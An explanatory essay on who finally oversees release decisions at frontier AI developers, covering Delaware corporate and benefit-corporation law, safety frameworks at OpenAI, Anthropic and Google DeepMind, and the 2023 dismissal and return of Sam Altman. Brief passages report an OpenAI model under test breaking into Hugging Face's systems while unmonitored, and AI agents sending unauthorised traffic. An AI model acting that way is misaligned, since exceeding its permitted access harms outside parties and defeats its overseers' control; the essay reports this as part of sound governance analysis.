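# Who finally oversees decisions at frontier AI developers

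## What a chain of oversight is and how one can end

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their managers make decisions that affect people well beyond the company, such as how long to test a model and whether to release it. The managers usually answer to a board of directors, and the directors to whoever elects them. A chain of oversight is a sequence of people and bodies in which each can appoint, remove, overrule or punish the one before. The chain ends at the person, body or arrangement beyond which no one can reverse a decision.

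Before a company releases a powerful new model, for example, staff test it and write up what they found. The chief executive reads a summary and approves a date. The board could stop the release, because it can give the chief executive orders. Shareholders elect the board, and the company's charter, the founding document it files with a state government, sets how many votes each shareholder has. State corporation law determines what a charter may contain. A legislature wrote that law and can rewrite it, and voters elect the legislature. Those voters will almost never hear of the release before it happens. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, the people further up the chain cannot take them back and can only punish the release.

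### The regress and its five end points

If every overseer needs an overseer, the chain must stop at someone nobody oversees, loop back to an earlier overseer, or run out at a point where no one in particular is the next overseer.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) took the problem from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Those guards need guards of their own, and so on, but "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Sharing guards among several clients does not help much, since each guard can only watch so much. Hurwicz thought that real chains often end well anyway. He imagined three guards, where the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. This works only if being watched makes a guard honest.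 In another of his cases, being watched did not keep officials honest. They took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, until higher judicial officials who wanted promotion set up a sting. Philosophers still dispute whether there must be a final authority.

At AI companies the chain can end in five ways:

- with one holder of power whom nobody checks, such as a founder with most of the votes;
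- with several bodies that check each other, as in Hurwicz's circle;
- with a public authority, such as a court, a regulator or a legislature;
- with a dispersed group, such as voters or thousands of small shareholders, who have power only if enough of them act together;
- with nobody identifiable, because the rules assign the decision to no one, or because each body believes that another one holds it.

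An end with nobody identifiable is the hardest to notice, since an organisation chart always has a name at the top.

### Five questions for an ordinary company

In practice, we can find where a chain of oversight ends by asking five questions: who appoints the decision-maker, who can remove them, who is informed, who can overrule them, and who can change the rules that determine the other four answers.

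Tern Systems is a hypothetical company with five directors and ten million shares of a single class. Like Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company, it is a Delaware corporation. The directors make up the board. The officers, including the chief executive, run the company from day to day.

Shareholders elect the directors at a yearly meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise, and the candidate with the most votes wins each seat. Shareholders who vote together and hold 5,000,001 of Tern's 10,000,000 shares can therefore fill all five board seats. A charter can reduce this majority control by letting shareholders put all their votes on one candidate. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* leaves the choice of officers to the board or to the bylaws, the company's internal rules, and at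 Tern the board chooses them.

Removing a director is harder than electing one. Holders of a majority of all the shares entitled to vote can dismiss any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. At Tern that takes 5,000,001 votes, however few shareholders take part. Electing a director can take about half as many, because a meeting needs only a majority of the shares present, and a majority of those wins a two-way contest. Shareholders who never vote therefore make sitting directors harder to remove. *Avoiding Tripwires*, by the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that generally only shareholders can remove a director, so the other directors can't easily get rid of a bad colleague.

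Directors can see much more of a company's information than shareholders can. A director may examine the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. A shareholder must make a sworn written demand and show a proper purpose, and may then see only the records on a short statutory list, which includes minutes, annual accounts and materials the board received in connection with its actions. To get anything else, the shareholder must usually prove a compelling need in court. So if Tern's testers wrote an alarming report and the chief executive released the model without showing the report to the board, the report would probably not be on the list.

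The Delaware Code puts the company's business under the direction of the board, so the board can cancel a release that the chief executive has approved. Tern's shareholders cannot cancel it themselves, but they can elect new directors and hope that those directors cancel it, which may take months. Courts do not intervene in product launches unless the directors have broken a legal duty.

The board and the shareholders share amendment power, the power to change the rules. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to propose a change to the charter first, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding shares to approve it. The online textbook Open Casebook points out that neither side can amend the charter against the other's will. The charter is subject to Delaware's general corporation law, and Jenkins (2026)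 reported that the state's constitution requires two thirds of the members of each legislative house to approve any change to that law.

Tern's chain has no single end point. Shareholders, a dispersed group, have the final say over appointment and removal. Directors and shareholders check each other on changes to the charter, and a legislature controls the statute. If one investor buys 51% of the shares, that investor controls both appointments and the charter, because the investor can elect every director, have them propose any amendment, and vote it through. The legislature and the courts would still be outside the investor's control.

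A second class of shares can change who oversees a company just as much. A charter may give one class extra votes or the right to elect particular directors. If a class elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. A change that would weaken a class's rights generally also needs that class's consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped draft a design of this kind as Anthropic's outside counsel, and they describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under that design, shares with almost no financial value eventually carry the right to elect most of the board.

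### Formal and real authority

All of this concerns legal rights. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." Their paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, models how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

A superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several, or none. At the start neither knows what any project is worth. By putting in effort the superior learns everything with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*; otherwise each learns nothing. An informed superior picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because a blind pick could turn out much worse and his favourite is worth at least something to her. If neither is informed, they do nothing. Her expected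 payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is what her favourite project would bring her, *α* is the fraction of *B* that she can expect from his favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term is the rubber stamp.

In an invented example, Tern's board learns enough to judge one release in five for itself, and the chief executive learns enough to judge nine in ten. The board keeps all its formal authority but really decides only 20% of cases. The chief executive decides 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8% neither knows enough to judge, so nothing happens.

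Aghion and Tirole found that superiors lose real authority when they are overloaded, must decide in a hurry, or share the role with several others. They give the example of directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them, when they usually have to approve it. Delaware law makes this comfortable for directors because it fully protects those who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. A distrustful board could refuse to release anything it did not understand, but refusing is harder for an AI company's board than for the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who loses nothing by doing nothing. Every month of delay hurts a company that is racing competitors.

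### Whom the directors serve

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on someone else's behalf or for a stated purpose. In an ordinary Delaware company, they act on behalf of the shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarises the long-standing rule that directors must seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Tern's board may therefore hold back a dangerous model because lawsuits and scandal would hurt the company, but not simply to make the world safer at the shareholders' lasting expense.

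A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. In Delaware it is normally a nonstock corporation, which may have members who elect its governing board. A majority of the directors can rewrite the charter, unless the charter requires the members' approval. If the directors also choose their own successors, the board is the answer to three of the five questions (who appoints, who removes and who changes the rules). The only outside check left is the law, including the state attorneys general who supervise charities and who became important at OpenAI.

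A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A reader might infer that members of the public, or at least those who were harmed, could sue if the directors ignored this benefit.

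Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue the board of a public benefit corporation for weighing the public's interest badly. Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions give directors no duty to the people who stand to gain from the named benefit or to those whom the company's conduct affects. Under section 367, only shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough where that is less than 2%. These provisions are current, since the changes described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) affect only sections 242, 275 and 312. Someone harmed by a model may still have a claim under ordinary injury law.

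The stake a shareholder needs in order to sue depends heavily on whether the company is listed. At an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the required 2% is $10 billion of stock, which only a few investors could afford. Once that company lists its shares, the requirement falls to $2 million of stock. In either case, the person who sues is an investor and has an investor's reasons for suing.

Even large shareholders can fail to overturn a board's decision. The first Delaware ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors, the Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students. MPower was short of cash and accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. According to Glover and Korn's *Delaware Court of Chancery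 Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), holders of more than half the stock demanded a vote, and the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one, but the board held none. Holders of roughly 30% sued. The court dismissed the case under section 365(b), which treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The judge read that last phrase as ruling out only waste, which is roughly a deal in which the company gets nothing for what it gives.

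The ruling is narrower than it may look. The shareholders conceded that the directors who approved the deal were disinterested, and had not asked for the company's records before suing. The judge left open whether a sale of control calls for closer scrutiny. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, note that the complaint was mainly about the shareholders' financial interests. No court has yet ruled on a suit by investors who think a board neglected the public's interests. So far, the statute has given directors more freedom from their own shareholders without giving anyone outside the company a way to check how they use it.

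Outsiders may not learn how the directors use it. The board must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, against objectives and standards that it sets itself. The public sees the report only if the company chooses to publish it or its charter or bylaws require publication.

A public benefit corporation can also change its public benefit. Until 2020, Delaware law required a supermajority of shareholders to approve converting one into an ordinary corporation. The legislature dropped that requirement, so the board and a bare majority of the shares can now remove the public purpose altogether, unless the charter requires a larger vote. If it does, reducing that requirement takes the same larger vote.

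## Who decides inside the company whether a model is released

Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, but boards don't manage model releases. The large AI developers set out their release procedures in safety frameworks, policies that explain how the company will test for catastrophic risks and who will act on the results. Twelve developers have published a framework since a 2024 summit in Seoul. Each company wrote its own and can change it.

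### OpenAI's procedure

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on a new model in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. If the results are unclear, the group can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by human experts. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A "Critical" model could open an unprecedented route to such harm.

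If a model crosses a threshold, staff write a second report, on safeguards. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

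The recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive or designee also appoints the advisory group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI's board can review a release decision and reverse it. Its Safety and Security Committee can look into the process and demand reports, and since 2025 it has also had a separate legal power to halt a release. The framework does not require the chief executive to wait for the board or the committee before launching a model. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, and OpenAI publishes results for major releases, redacting them where it thinks necessary.

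OpenAI is replacing this version of its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. The chief executive's role had not changed by November, when *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) said the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or a designated alternative.

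OpenAI has stopped work under these rules at least once. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model, and paused some of the work. By 18 August it had also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, made Astra the first model the company had rated Critical. A harder case for these rules would be one where the advisory group wanted to stop and the chief executive did not.

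The framework had already failed in another way. During testing, before anyone had decided to release it, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Monitoring was not running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Accounts also conflict over who now does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

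### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Until February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive decided whether to release a model together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from May 2025. Under that version, staff sent the two executives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The executives shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees received it before release, along with the safeguards report and any feedback from inside or outside the company. They therefore had time to object, but Anthropic did not need their consent.

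Under version 2.2, staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a separate route to members of the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct.

Version 3 replaced these rules in February 2026. When Anthropic listed its shares that November, Stokel-Walker found that the company's prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule that the decision goes to the board.

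Google DeepMind's policy is vaguer. Under version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can go into general release only after a corporate governance body accepts the case that it is safe. The company also aims to tell government authorities if such a model poses a material risk to public safety. Stelling and colleagues found that the framework left changes to its own text to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether those bodies advise or oversee. Outside readers can't tell from the policy who signs off a launch or who could overrule that person.

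### Who can change the rules

At OpenAI, a change to the Preparedness Framework goes through the same steps as a release. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can therefore change the rules for their own decisions unless the board steps in. OpenAI revised the framework substantially in 2025. Among other changes, it stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, on the grounds that persuasion did not fit the new definition of severe harm, and gave safety drills a lower priority.

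State law has made some of this process public. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with California's law on frontier AI (OpenAI, 2026). The document refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework for details of who decides on deployment, and calls that framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. The company's lawyers oversee changes to the new document. They must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than approval, and OpenAI must publish those changes with reasons within 30 days. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although the developer can still loosen that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

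Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally in version 3. Version 2.2 required the board to approve such a change and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees had no veto over the policy, although they can elect most of the board.

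Anthropic argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the world could become less safe because the least careful developers would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made much the same argument in Perrigo's Time article, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). According to Perrigo, the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried in the same article that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm.

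The old promise already had an exception. Version 2.2 let Anthropic consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause, but it requires the company to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Stelling and colleagues object that if companies measure risk against each other, standards can fall at all of them at once.

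Anthropic's argument is reasonable as a claim about a single company's options, and a pause by one developer may well achieve little. But the people who made the promise also judged when it had become too hard to keep, and they will now judge whether Anthropic is ahead and whether the danger is significant. Outsiders should not count on a commitment as a limit if the board can drop it when it becomes hard to keep.

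### How often the board really decides

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a board's right to reverse a release gives it real authority only when the directors know enough to use it. Suppose the board is informed in 20% of cases and management in 80%. The board then decides 20% of cases, management decides the 64% in which only management is informed, and in the other 16% neither is informed.

These figures assume that the board and management learn independently, and that no project goes ahead unless someone informed chooses it. The model also assumes that management cares which project goes ahead and does not respond to bonuses.

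At least two of these assumptions do not hold for AI releases. Directors learn about a model mostly from management's reports, so the two sides do not learn independently. If the board understands a case only when management does too, the board still decides 20% of cases, but management decides 60% and the share that nobody understands rises to 20%.

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model and the board may reverse that decision, so it stands if the board has no view. With the original numbers, management's choice stands in 80% of cases, including the 16% in which management understands the model no better than the board does. If the company has already set a launch date, many of those cases will probably end in a launch.

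Even a developer's own staff can take a long time to understand what they are seeing. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents under test in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A director who relied on those engineers would have learned of the problem at least two months late.

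A better-informed board would help, though Aghion and Tirole found a cost. Management works to understand a project partly because its own proposal might pass, and that is less likely when the board usually has a view of its own. Suppose a successful proposal is worth *b* to management and the effort needed to be informed with probability *e* costs *be*²/2. Management then chooses *e* to maximise

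(1 − *E*)·*e·b* − *be*²/2

which gives *e* = 1 − *E*. If the board raised *E* from 0.2 to 0.5, *e* would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The board would decide 50% of cases and management 25%, and the share in which nobody is informed would rise from 16% to 25%. The effect is probably weaker in safety testing, because a developer has to test its models anyway to satisfy customers and the law.

### Whether anyone can say no

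Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as more than a formal right: identifiable people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what was done, and must have something to lose if they fail to. The power to warn, audit or recommend is not enough. A company that claims to have such control should be able to name a person, give the date the arrangement took effect, and provide a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It should also cite a case in which someone used the power to stop the system or tested it under independent observation, or admit that there has been none.

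OpenAI passes parts of this test. The framework is dated and gives the decision to an identifiable office, and the Astra pause was a real stop. Detection was poor in the summer of 2026. The Safety Advisory Group challenges decisions before the chief executive makes them, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want, but they also want the challenger's pay and promotion not to depend on the decision going through, and the group's members are company leaders appointed by the chief executive. The paper's example of a proper stop is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can launch a model even if the advisory group unanimously votes no.

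Whether the board can reverse a release depends on how the company makes the model available. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo harm already done. If people can download the weights, the board's right to reverse the decision is useful only before launch, and the framework does not guarantee that the board will review the decision by then.

They also ask whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. Since February 2026, Anthropic has made no unconditional promise that it would.

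The test is too easy to pass in one respect, because a chief executive who is publicly named, can halt any model and has done so meets most of the internal requirements even if nobody can overrule a decision to release one. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask separately who outside the company can intervene, and find that at most developers outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They draw their proposals from older institutions such as bank supervision, and acknowledge that none of the theories they cite shows the proposals would work for AI.

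### Governance scores and internal audit

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the companies' written frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion range from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and discretionary wording such as "may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed all the scores. The median governance score was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the group would have reached 75%.

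| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less |
| Oversight body beyond the board | 0% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| External audit or review | 50% | 75% | 10% |

These scores assess what companies' documents say and don't measure whether the companies follow them. OpenAI scored 90% for board oversight because of the passage that lets the committee review decisions and the board reverse them, but the score doesn't reflect how often either has happened. The researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results its framework had promised. The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 and may not hold for version 3. The researchers may also have a conflict of interest, because they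 did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and G42 has the second-highest governance score. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score.

The low scores for internal audit matter most for the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model. Seven of the twelve companies got 0%, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. An internal audit team is independent of senior management, checks whether the company's risk management works, and reports to the board. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett argues that such a team could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. The board would then have a source of information that management does not control, which would raise *E*.

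Schuett also notes that audits slow a company down, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot bad practice. The last limit is serious because a developer's own engineers can watch a warning sign for two months without understanding it. G42 promises internal audits of whether staff follow its policy, but these would not reveal that the policy itself was inadequate. An auditor who finds a serious problem the week before a launch can only report it, and the directors would still have to overrule the chief executive to stop the launch.

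## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted him out gave up their seats. Employees and investors got the dismissal reversed, although nobody had a legal right to overrule the board.

### A board that chose its own members

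OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. According to the article *Non-profit motives*, it later claimed to have received only about $130 million of the $1 billion its backers had pledged, and it needed far more for computing power and staff. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

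Microsoft held 49% of the for-profit company, as Crouse reported in *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (2023). Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors and could not tell them what to do, as Confino (2023) explained, although a holder of 49% of an ordinary company would come close to choosing the board. The for-profit company's operating agreement also gave the duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's later plans to restructure.

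The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, so the directors could in principle cut OpenAI's biggest investor off from future models by declaring that the company had reached it.

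The nonprofit's first bylaws are in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it filed with California's attorney general. Under those bylaws the directors were also the corporation's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. The board appointed the officers and could dismiss them at any time, with or without cause. The directors could therefore appoint and remove both the chief executive and one another, overrule any decision, and change the rules. The original bylaws allowed at most seven directors, but the board began 2023 with nine, so OpenAI had changed at least one provision by then.

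The remaining question is who is informed, and here the directors were in a much weaker position. Each had a right to inspect the company's records, but a director has to know what to look for. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024).

No investor, employee or user could vote the directors out, though a state attorney general could have sued if they had misused the charity's assets. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of principles separate from its Delaware certificate of incorporation, that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. Humanity as a whole has no way to enforce that duty by voting or suing.

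The original bylaws also let a bare majority act by surprise. As directors, they could act without a meeting only if all of them agreed in writing, and a meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to everyone on the board, including Altman. As members, however, a majority could sign a written consent with no meeting and no notice. Four directors out of six could therefore remove the other two from the board. Those four would then be the whole board and could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent. (Confusingly, the Delaware certificate in the same filing has a clause saying that the corporation has no members at all.)

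### 17 to 21 November

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing Altman would have taken five votes. Three directors left during the year, leaving six: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. A majority was now four, so if Altman and Brockman voted together, all four other directors would have to vote against them. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025), Sutskever says he had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

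On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director. They told him on a video call and announced it within the hour. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), they said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

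The directors also removed Brockman from the board, which he had chaired. Brockman had not known the meeting would happen, according to Fortune (2023). According to the statement, he would stay at the company, but he quit the same afternoon, and three senior researchers then quit too.

On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The board discussed bringing him back, and the press reported that it had agreed in principle to resign but then let the deadline pass. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard about calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In texts that became evidence in a 2026 trial, Altman asked Murati, the interim chief executive, whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

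That weekend the directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever's deposition is the main source for this. He remembered a call in which Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He did not know which company had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the proposal but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Drew, reporting on the deposition for The Information, wrote that the deal could have put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in charge of OpenAI.

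On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other executives wanted Altman back and a new board, but the directors looked for someone else to run the company. Two candidates reportedly turned them down before Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, accepted and became OpenAI's third chief executive in four days. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that the company announced his appointment on Monday.

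Microsoft responded on Monday by hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. In a letter to the board, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the directors did. Microsoft was ready to employ all of them, according to Altman's message to staff on his return, which OpenAI published. The employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman came back.

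Sutskever also signed the letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Even without him, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four directors, and they could legally have kept Shear in the job for as long as they were willing to accept the consequences.

Altman and the board settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman accepted an independent inquiry into what had happened. By the end of the month, OpenAI had given Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

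### Why the directors dismissed him

Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry and assigned it to the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs. The report itself stayed private, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted.

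According to the summary, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down. It found that the dismissal did not stem from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. It faulted the directors for acting quickly and for failing to warn important stakeholders, investigate fully or let Altman answer their concerns. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

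WilmerHale did not rule out a lack of candour towards the board as a cause of Altman's dismissal. The firm found that the statement of 17 November accurately described the directors' reasons, chiefly that Altman had not been candid with them, but the summary contains no finding on whether they were right to believe this. These findings were easy to read as an acquittal because OpenAI announced them together with the board's full confidence in Altman and his return as a director.

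In a joint reply quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Altman conceded only that he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

In May 2024 Toner gave examples, saying that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT or his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described what they called psychological abuse by Altman and had shown the directors screenshots as evidence. Her account is consistent with WilmerHale's findings, because a board can lose confidence in a chief executive who misinforms it about safety checks without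 believing that any particular product is dangerous.

Sutskever gave much more detail in his deposition. He said the outside directors had asked him for evidence, and he had sent them a 52-page memo. It opened by claiming that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against each other. Sutskever wanted the directors to dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about him "disappear".

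The evidence in the memo was mostly second-hand. Sutskever believed that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people they described. One passage concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched that month, had to go before the company's Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether it had done so, Sutskever said he did not know. In hindsight, he had not known Altman's position either, though he thought at the time that he did. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

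More of the witnesses testified in spring 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to trial. Murati said Altman had been "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley described a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She also said doubts had been growing about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the for-profit company, when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

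Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy and that there had been "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and criticised how it had handled his removal. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Musk's case was about the company's shift towards profit, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the dismissal.

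The accusations against Altman agree closely, but they are less independent than they look because much of Sutskever's evidence came from Murati. Some of the other evidence cannot have come from her. Toner and McCauley knew at first hand what Altman had or hadn't told the board. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes similar memos by Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020, although he now runs a competitor. The directors probably had good reason to distrust what Altman told them, but it is less clear that they had checked enough of the evidence to dismiss him that Friday.

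### Whether the board's authority was real

One explanation of the reversal is that the directors had all the authority they needed but explained their decision badly. Although they had a 52-page memo, they gave the staff only one sentence about candour. Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", and WilmerHale found that none of the directors had anticipated the turmoil. Unlike the board, Altman's side had a simple story to tell over the weekend. This explanation accounts well for how quickly the staff united against the directors.

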